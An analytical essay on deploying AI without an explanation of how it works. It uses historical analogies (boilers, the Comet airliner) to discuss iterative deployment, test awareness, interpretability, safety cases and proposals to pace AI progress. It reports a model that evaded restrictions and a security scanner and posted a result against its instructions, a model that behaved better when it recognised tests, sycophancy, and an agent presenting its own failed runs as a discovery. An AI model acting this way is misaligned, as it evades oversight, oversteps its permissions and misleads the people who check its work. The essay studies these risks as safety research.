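Explosions were 77% below the expected rate in the first year and 42% below it in 1860. The pressure test didn't depend on a theory of boilers. A boiler that holds 150 pounds per square inch today is unlikely to burst at 100 tomorrow, whatever flaws its metal has.

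But the rate had already fallen by nine-tenths between 1825 and 1852. Some of the drop came from practical fixes. Boatmen knew that explosions followed low water, though not why. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft, so they stopped whenever a boat docked, while the fire kept burning. A separate pump solved this without anyone needing to explain the explosions. Research also helped. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside them turned into explosive gas. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government support for such research may have done more for safety than the laws did.

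Inspection also missed some defects. In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. It had passed an inspection three months earlier, and investigators blamed a hidden defect. The disaster led to stricter rules and, in 1914, to ASME's first national boiler code. By about 1970 explosions had almost stopped, although steam pressures in power stations had risen from about 10 atmospheres to 160. Thomson credits better operation and inspection, but also better steel, better welding and a better understanding of how metal fractures, so we can't tell how much the rules would have achieved without the science.

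Drug trials need even less theory. If researchers decide at random who gets a drug, they can learn whether it helps without knowing how. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) points out that the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, lists its mechanism as unknown. Trials are still needed when the mechanism is known, because the makers of COX-2 drugs knew how the drugs worked and still didn't foresee the heart attacks. However, a trial supports conclusions only about patients and doses like those in the trial, and its results still apply later because the drug doesn't change.

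### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, calls the use of answers without explanations "intellectual debt". The name comes from technical debt, which programmers run up when they make quick changes to software that complicate later work. In both cases, people benefit now and may face problems later. Zittrain gives three reasons to worry.

One argument for needing an explanation is that people who don't know how a system works can't predict how it will handle unusual inputs. In one adversarial example, students at MIT altered a picture of a cat so that an image classifier labeled it guacamole with complete confidence.

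Another is that unexplained systems interact. In 2011 two booksellers were pricing the same book on Amazon by formula. One charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059% of the first one's price. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At one round of repricing a day, a book that started at $100 would take 41 days to pass $1.7 million, about its price when a biologist noticed. Each formula was simple and sensible on its own. Testing for interactions also quickly becomes impractical, because ten drugs can combine in 1,013 ways and twenty in more than a million.

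The third worry is that companies may be satisfied with answers alone and keep their data secret, while universities leave theory for better-funded research. In that case, nobody would work out the missing explanations.

Zittrain accepts that people will sometimes have good reason to use technology nobody can explain. He thinks it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown, and he sees no need for a theory behind a pizza recipe generator. He proposes a "balance sheet", a public record of where people rely on unexplained answers, and would give academics access to some of the hidden data and algorithms. Researchers could then start with the riskiest cases.

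The comparison with debt is imperfect because a borrower usually knows how much is due, while nobody knows what problems an unexplained model will cause. A late explanation may also be useless if the developer has already replaced the model. And an early explanation doesn't guarantee safety, as the history of reward hacking shows.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, carried its first passengers in May 1952. It flew so high that its cabin pressure had to be 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside. Its metal skin therefore stretched and relaxed on every flight, and repeated stretching can crack metal, a process engineers call fatigue.

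British rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent damage. De Havilland tested a section of the Comet's cabin to twice the working pressure. The company and the regulator both believed that a cabin undamaged by this test would never fail from fatigue in normal use, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). In 1953 de Havilland also repeatedly pressurized the same section to working pressure, and it lasted about 16,000 cycles before cracking at the corner of a window. The company wanted a life of 10,000 flights, so the cabin looked very safe.

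In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. De Havilland modified every part that anyone thought might have caused the breakup, and Comets returned to service ten weeks after the crash. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples after 900 flights, killing 21.

Investigators then put a used Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. The cabin burst at a window corner after about 3,060 real and simulated flights. De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the corners, less than half the metal's strength of about 65,000. The investigators estimated from gauge readings that the stress at the very edge was 43,000. De Havilland doubted this figure because it implied a stress of 86,000 in the test at double pressure, which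 the metal should not have survived.

The explanation is that the metal at the corners had yielded slightly, which relieved the stress. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the US aviation regulator, adds that this made the corners more resistant to fatigue. The strength test had toughened the section that de Havilland later used for the fatigue test. Comets in passenger service had not gone through the same strength test, and their cabins lasted only about 1,000 flights.

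The Comet crashes are usually cited to show the danger of not understanding a technology, but they also show the danger of a bad test. Engineers knew that fatigue existed, and the inquiry found that de Havilland had followed good practice for the time. A fatigue test on a previously untested cabin would have exposed the problem without any new theory, and British rules began to require such a test in 1956. An explanation mattered most after the first crash, when de Havilland didn't know the cause and changed many things without fixing the cabin.

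### Learning by releasing

OpenAI argues that developers can't foresee every problem from theory and have to learn from use. When it expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all intellectual work as well as a person) to arrive suddenly, it treated each system with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, instead describes progress as continuous. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, its developer learns from releasing it how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

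Deploying a model without an explanation works if people can see early failures and recover from them. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o met both conditions, since users noticed the flattery within days and OpenAI could restore the old model. People can't see the failure when a model hides its cheating, and they can't recover this way when a model's weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies.

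OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a better example than GPT-4o. The company let some staff use a new model that could work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes tried to get around restrictions, which the usual pre-release tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the work as a whole. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught many more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

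Only OpenAI staff used the model, so this wasn't deployment in the sense used for the dates in earlier sections. The case suggests that developers can get much of the benefit of release from closely watched internal use. But even then, OpenAI couldn't fully undo one of the model's actions. The model posted a research result on a public website against its instructions, and although OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, other people had already seen the method and used it. The leak was harmless, but a dangerous one would have been just as hard to undo.

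Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that a 2025 post by the company puts the burden of proof on people who warn of danger, because it favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Evidence that strong may appear only after the system has failed.

### Failures with no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that trial and error will fail when it matters most. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that researchers have to make AI safe on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if they have got it wrong. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then trust their methods on a system that differs from all of those. Aviation survived the fatal Comet crashes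 and learned from them, but if such an AI system failed, nobody would be left to change the rules.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters for iterative deployment. Suppose that every new generation of models brings one serious surprise, and that a share q of such surprises is beyond recovery. After n generations,

chance of at least one unrecoverable failure = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is zero, releasing systems and learning from them is a sensible policy. If q is 1%, the cumulative chance reaches 18% after 20 generations, and if q is 10%, it reaches 88%. OpenAI doesn't assume q is zero, since its post lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms. OpenAI says it may test riskier systems in secure settings or limit them to trusted users.

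Nobody can measure q, and critics of Yudkowsky and Soares think practice will teach developers more than the two accept. If abilities grow gradually, weaker systems should show milder versions of the faults that stronger ones would have. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work internally, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that real examples of the predicted problems are starting to appear. He thinks developers who get the early stages right could be more confident about the next generation too, but adds that they might not be.

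Requiring an explanation wouldn't fully address Yudkowsky and Soares's concern either. Researchers would have to develop it on today's models, and it might not hold for stronger ones, much as induction heads explained few-shot learning less well in larger models. So Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of stronger models, rather than just asking companies to study them for longer.

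### Do results carry over to stronger models?

Much of this disagreement is about whether developers can learn enough about future models by testing current ones. If they can, boiler-style testing and iterative deployment both look reasonable, but if they can't, a good record may falsely reassure them.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Behaviour is harder to forecast than loss or familiar test scores. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction and returned to the user, so tests based on short tasks had seemed adequate. Its long-running model kept trying instead. That persistence also made the model useful for hard problems, which suggests that a gain in ability can undermine an old safety result without a new fault in training. OpenAI had already warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

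Models can also surprise us by behaving better than expected. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 resisted its teammates' cheats, unlike an earlier Claude model in a similar study. Stronger models therefore aren't always worse behaved, but this doesn't make their behaviour easier to predict.

### Does a model behave the same when nobody is testing it?

Some language models, unlike boilers, can distinguish an inspection from ordinary use. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it took the most ethical action.

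Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Then

measured rate = share of tests it doesn't recognise × rate when it doesn't recognise them

If the rate is 8% when the model detects no test, and it detects nine tests in ten, testers will measure 0.8%. If it detects every test, they will measure zero, and running more tests of the same kind won't help.

Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it, much as OpenAI subtracted the toxic persona from its misaligned models. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases, which shows that the original score of zero was misleading. The rate customers would see could differ from 8%, because the correction was only partial and the tests were built to provoke bad behaviour.

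A model can behave differently in tests and in use even when it doesn't recognise the test. OpenAI's tests of its long-running model were too short, and its tests of GPT-4o didn't measure sycophancy. OpenAI concludes that test conditions will never perfectly match real ones. The Comet's test section also differed from the real aircraft, but de Havilland could fix that by testing an ordinary cabin. The problem is harder to fix when a model looks for signs of a test, because making the test more realistic may only delay when the next model recognises it.

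### Full explanations or useful tools

The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 has become an example in a dispute among interpretability researchers. Anthropic's team repaired a safety test without knowing how most of the model worked. Nanda, who led the analysis of the modular addition circuit, thinks more researchers should aim for results like this.

Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a network's full mechanism. The team now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and checks its progress on measurable tasks that stand in for those problems. In a talk from the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda argued for work that researchers can check on today's models.

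Experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 improving them on measures such as how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. It learned more from practical trials. For example, it had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

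Nanda has instead become a convert to probes. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect one thing, such as a harmful request:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A probe computes a score by multiplying each activation by a fitted weight, adding up the results, and adding a constant. If the score is above zero, the probe raises an alarm. The probe therefore describes the model's activations without explaining how the model produces them. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

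*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher at OpenAI, replies that the ambitious programme is far from dead. It points to progress in finding simpler circuits that match the model's behaviour more rigorously, including the work on sparse models that found the circuit for closing quotation marks. It also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is actually happening.

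So far, Nanda is right about the near term. The useful results for safety have come from partial understanding, and full explanations exist only for small networks or narrow tasks. But a probe fitted to one model may fail on the next, or on inputs unlike those it was fitted to, and its output won't show that it has failed. Understanding the mechanism could help researchers predict when this will happen. Partial understanding and full explanation are therefore both worth pursuing, though a company that plans to release a model next month can use only existing tools.

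### What a safety case can rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers who don't know how a model works can still make a safety case using several kinds of evidence.

Developers might show that the model can't cause serious harm even when skilled testers try to make it. This argument depends on the model's abilities, not its intentions. It fails if the testers missed something the model can do, and it no longer applies when the next model can do more.

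They can also point to a clean record in limited use. If n independent sessions produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about

3 ÷ n

After 3,000 sessions without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. At that rate, a million customer sessions could still include 1,000 failures. The estimate also assumes that customers will use the model in the same way as the first users did, and that someone would have noticed any failure in the first 3,000 sessions.

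A third approach is to assume that something will go wrong and limit the damage. Boeing did this in the 1950s when it designed the 707 to be "fail-safe". If one part cracked, others could carry the load, and the structure would stop the crack from spreading, as the FAA explains. A fail-safe design doesn't require engineers to know when or where a crack will start. De Havilland instead gave the Comet a "safe life", a number of flights that its critical parts should last. Later standards combined the two ideas and added regular inspections.

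OpenAI's layers of safeguards follow similar reasoning, since several must fail before anyone comes to harm. If each of three safeguards misses 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, all three will miss only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

But if the checks all have the same blind spot, together they could still miss 10%. Independence is a fairly good assumption for well-separated metal parts, because where a crack forms doesn't depend on the inspection schedule. It is a weaker assumption for a capable model, which may do something close to searching for weak points in the checks. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the long-running model worked out what a security scanner checked for and got past it.

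Knowing the mechanism would help most in conditions that nobody has tried. An engineer who knows that stress concentrates at sharp corners can identify dangerous windows before an aircraft flies. Developers have only fragments of such knowledge about large language models, so their safety cases have to be narrower, covering a stated use with close monitoring and a quick way to stop. That can be enough for a chatbot that its maker can withdraw within a day, but not for a system whose first serious failure would be irreversible, because monitoring and withdrawal help only if there is still time to act.

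## Can explanation keep pace with faster AI progress?

The value of a late explanation depends on how much the technology has changed in the meantime. Aspirin hadn't changed by the time Vane explained it, but language models improve quickly, so it helps to measure how much they improve before an explanation arrives, as well as how many years it takes.

### Lags in doublings

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. For a lag of L months,

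doublings = L ÷ 3.6

growth in time horizon = 2^(L ÷ 3.6)

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon doubles five times during an 18-month lag, growing by a factor of 32. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, and 32 times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Emergent misalignment, first report to tested mechanism | 1 | 2 times |
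| 18 months | The example above | 5 | 32 times |
| 3.3 years | Median lag, with emergent misalignment included | 11 | about 2,000 times |
| 6 years | Median lag without it | 20 | about 1 million times |

The last row shows why this is an illustration, not a forecast. A million times 27 hours is about 14,000 years of one person's work, and nobody can time a person on a task that long.

Small errors in the doubling time also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But with a 10% error either way, growth over 18 months could be anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold, and growth over six years anywhere from about 300,000-fold to 5-million-fold.

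Progress on test tasks may also overstate progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time. The estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as what OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as what Google found. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap were constant, real work would be about 18 months behind the tests. Naam thinks the gap is widening. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much.

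How dangerous a model is depends on what it tends to do, what people let it do and how well they watch it, as well as on how long a task it can complete. Even if task length were measured perfectly, a horizon 32 times as long wouldn't make a model 32 times as dangerous. Some explanations also remain useful as models change. The linearity argument of 2014 still explains part of the weakness of today's image networks. The number of doublings roughly indicates how much the models in use will have changed by the time an explanation arrives, and so how much of it researchers would need to test again.

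### Amodei's timetable

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He argued that developers need to look inside a model to rule out deception, since a deceptive model would give reassuring answers to their questions. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very probably find any tendency to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses that users could exploit.

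In the essay, Amodei says he would "bet strongly" on such a checkup within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be three to nine years before the full checkup.

Amodei had some reasons for optimism. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and had begun to trace how features combine. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. In an exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools effectively. However, Amodei suspected that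 even a small model holds a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

The steam engine is a clear precedent for this lack of understanding, so Amodei's claim in the essay that it is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" is too strong.

"By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year, so in December 2026 Anthropic has between a few weeks and a year left. Researchers have made real progress since the essay, including OpenAI's work on the toxic persona and Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, but in both cases they had a particular problem in mind. "Most model problems" must include some that nobody has thought of, and OpenAI learned from watching its long-running model work, not from looking inside it, that the model evaded restrictions.

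In April 2026, Simon and colleagues still called mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgment than on mathematical laws. Anthropic therefore seems unlikely to meet its goal by the start of 2027, and would probably need a breakthrough to meet it by the end of that year. The goal also demands less than an explanation, because Anthropic could detect problems without knowing what causes them, for example with probes.

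### Can AI shorten the lag?

AI already helps with explanation. Anthropic, for example, used an AI system to label its 30 million features. AI's record in mathematics is one reason to hope it will soon do much more. OpenAI has announced new results on long-standing open problems, including advances in geometry, cryptography and complexity. Much of deep learning theory is mathematics too, so similar systems should be able to extend it.

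But a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. The theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about adversarial examples is correct, yet it probably doesn't apply to photographs. Theorists need assumptions that are simple enough to work with and roughly true of real networks, and finding them takes experiments and judgment as well as proofs.

AI is getting better at running the experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models.

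Many interpretability experiments consist of steps about this size, such as disabling one set of attention heads after another and repeating the same tests. Long projects would still need supervision. If a project has six steps, each depending on the last, and nobody corrects any failures, agents with a 46% success rate would finish

0.46^6 ≈ 0.9%

of such projects.

Faster experiments can shorten only part of the lag, because researchers also spend time deciding what to test and working out what the results mean. If experiments take up half of a six-year lag and AI makes them ten times as fast, the lag falls to 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 years, and even instant experiments couldn't bring it below three.

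Current models are weak at the research judgment that explanation requires. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

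*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. People make similar mistakes, as Šrndić and Laskov did in 2013 when they overrated their malware detector.

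METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These weaknesses may not last. Epoch AI has already dropped the task of making basic charts because a model now usually does it acceptably on the first try, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months.

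A bigger difficulty is that AI speeds up the development of new models as well as the study of old ones. If AI makes explanation a times as fast and progress in capabilities b times as fast, then

doublings during the lag = (L ÷ 3.6) × (b ÷ a)

If explanation and AI progress both go twice as fast, a six-year lag becomes a three-year lag, but it still spans 20 doublings. AI helps explanation catch up only if it speeds up explanation more than it speeds up AI progress.

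Some evidence about b comes from a METR finding, mentioned by Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of a, which may well be smaller, since AI improves fastest at work with automatically checkable results. Capabilities researchers have many benchmarks that can be scored automatically, while the quality of an explanation is partly a matter of judgment.

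### Could people check an explanation written by AI?

Simon and colleagues give three reasons for people to keep working on theory, even though some people argue that AI will understand itself before we do. Theory is already useful. AI is unlikely to solve the whole subject suddenly and alone, so breakthroughs will more likely come from scientists who work with AI. And unless people trust AI systems to police themselves, they will need to oversee them, which requires a theory that people can follow.

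The second reply is a prediction, and AI's results in mathematics make it less certain than it may have seemed in April. The third is the most convincing because it applies no matter who finds the explanation, but it holds only if people can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

Researchers can often check an explanation without having to trust its source. A computer can verify a proof, and researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling its parts and measuring how much of the behaviour disappears. The circuit for modular addition is easy to test, although it was hard to find.

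Large explanations are harder to check. A person who spent one minute on each label would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, to check the labels of 30 million features, so people would have to rely on a sample. If they checked 3,000 labels at random and found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 0.1%, but up to 30,000 labels could still be wrong, and those could include the label of a feature that matters for safety.

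Reward hacking is another danger. An AI trained to write explanations that score well on a set of tests may learn to write explanations that pass the tests but are wrong. A partial defence is to keep some tests secret and require the AI to predict how the model will behave on new inputs, or after a new change to its activations, before anyone runs the experiment. The theory of circuit efficiency gained credibility in the same way, by correctly predicting that networks could ungrok.

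People can use forecasts to check an explanation that is too complicated for anyone to follow. But they would know only that it had predicted well so far, which is another case of Zittrain's intellectual debt. They would also be least able to check it in conditions that nobody has thought to test, where they most need to.

### How much time would a slowdown gain?

Developers could also give researchers more time by improving models more slowly. If the doubling time were 7.2 months instead of 3.6, a three-year lag would span five doublings instead of ten.

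In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced two small steps of this kind at the end of November. Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company mainly wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable.

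Forecasters have estimated the effects with models of how AI research speeds itself up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably in part because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest forecasting model to study waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the industry. They found that the effects are modest because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered a stronger measure, in which companies move most of their computing power from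 capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Share of a six-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 0.1% |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days | 1.7% |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days | 6% |
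| 15% cap from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | Rapid self-improvement of AI | about a year | 17% |

All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, and the first three are more precise than anyone's knowledge of the subject justifies. But the estimates would have to be far too low for these measures to gain close to six years.

The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. A pause before training gives researchers longer to study existing models, but they can't explain what the next model does until it exists. A wait after training lets them study the new model, but the fastest explanation among the cases here, of emergent misalignment, came nearly four months after the first report, which is longer than the 90-day wait. With a year or two, researchers might find a plausible mechanism and a partial fix, as they had for adversarial examples by late 2015.

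Short delays are more useful for fixes than for explanations. Fixes often don't need an explanation, as when OpenAI returned to the old GPT-4o. Six weeks may be enough to strengthen security or add a monitor, but Amodei didn't claim it would be enough to explain a model. A comment under StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If some of them work on explanation, the lag could shorten.

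Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, it could reach a critical level within six more generations of Claude, and six waits total only 84 days. Amodei replies in effect that six weeks is a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that waited six years for an explanation would have stopped being competitive long before it got one.

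Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland instead sees the same competition as a reason governments need an international agreement, if making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project favors pausing research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate such an agreement. The lags support Lifland on how much time explanation needs, but they don't show whether China would agree or whether safety needs a full explanation.

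Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested tying the slowdown to understanding rather than to the calendar. In September Pachocki hoped that the industry would slow down, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). A newer proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would have developers agree on limits that they won't cross until the "ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which is another way of expressing a language model's loss:

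perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers can forecast loss well, so they would know before training whether a model was likely to cross the limit. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training. Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could cheat, for instance with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would look high.

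The milestone would be at least as hard to define. For adversarial examples, researchers had a plausible mechanism in a small model in 2014 but still lacked a tested mechanism for the whole cause twelve years later, so whether they had met the milestone would depend on which it required. It might work better to require developers to predict, before testing a new model, how often it will cheat on a set of tasks that outsiders choose, and to raise the limit only after several such predictions had come close.
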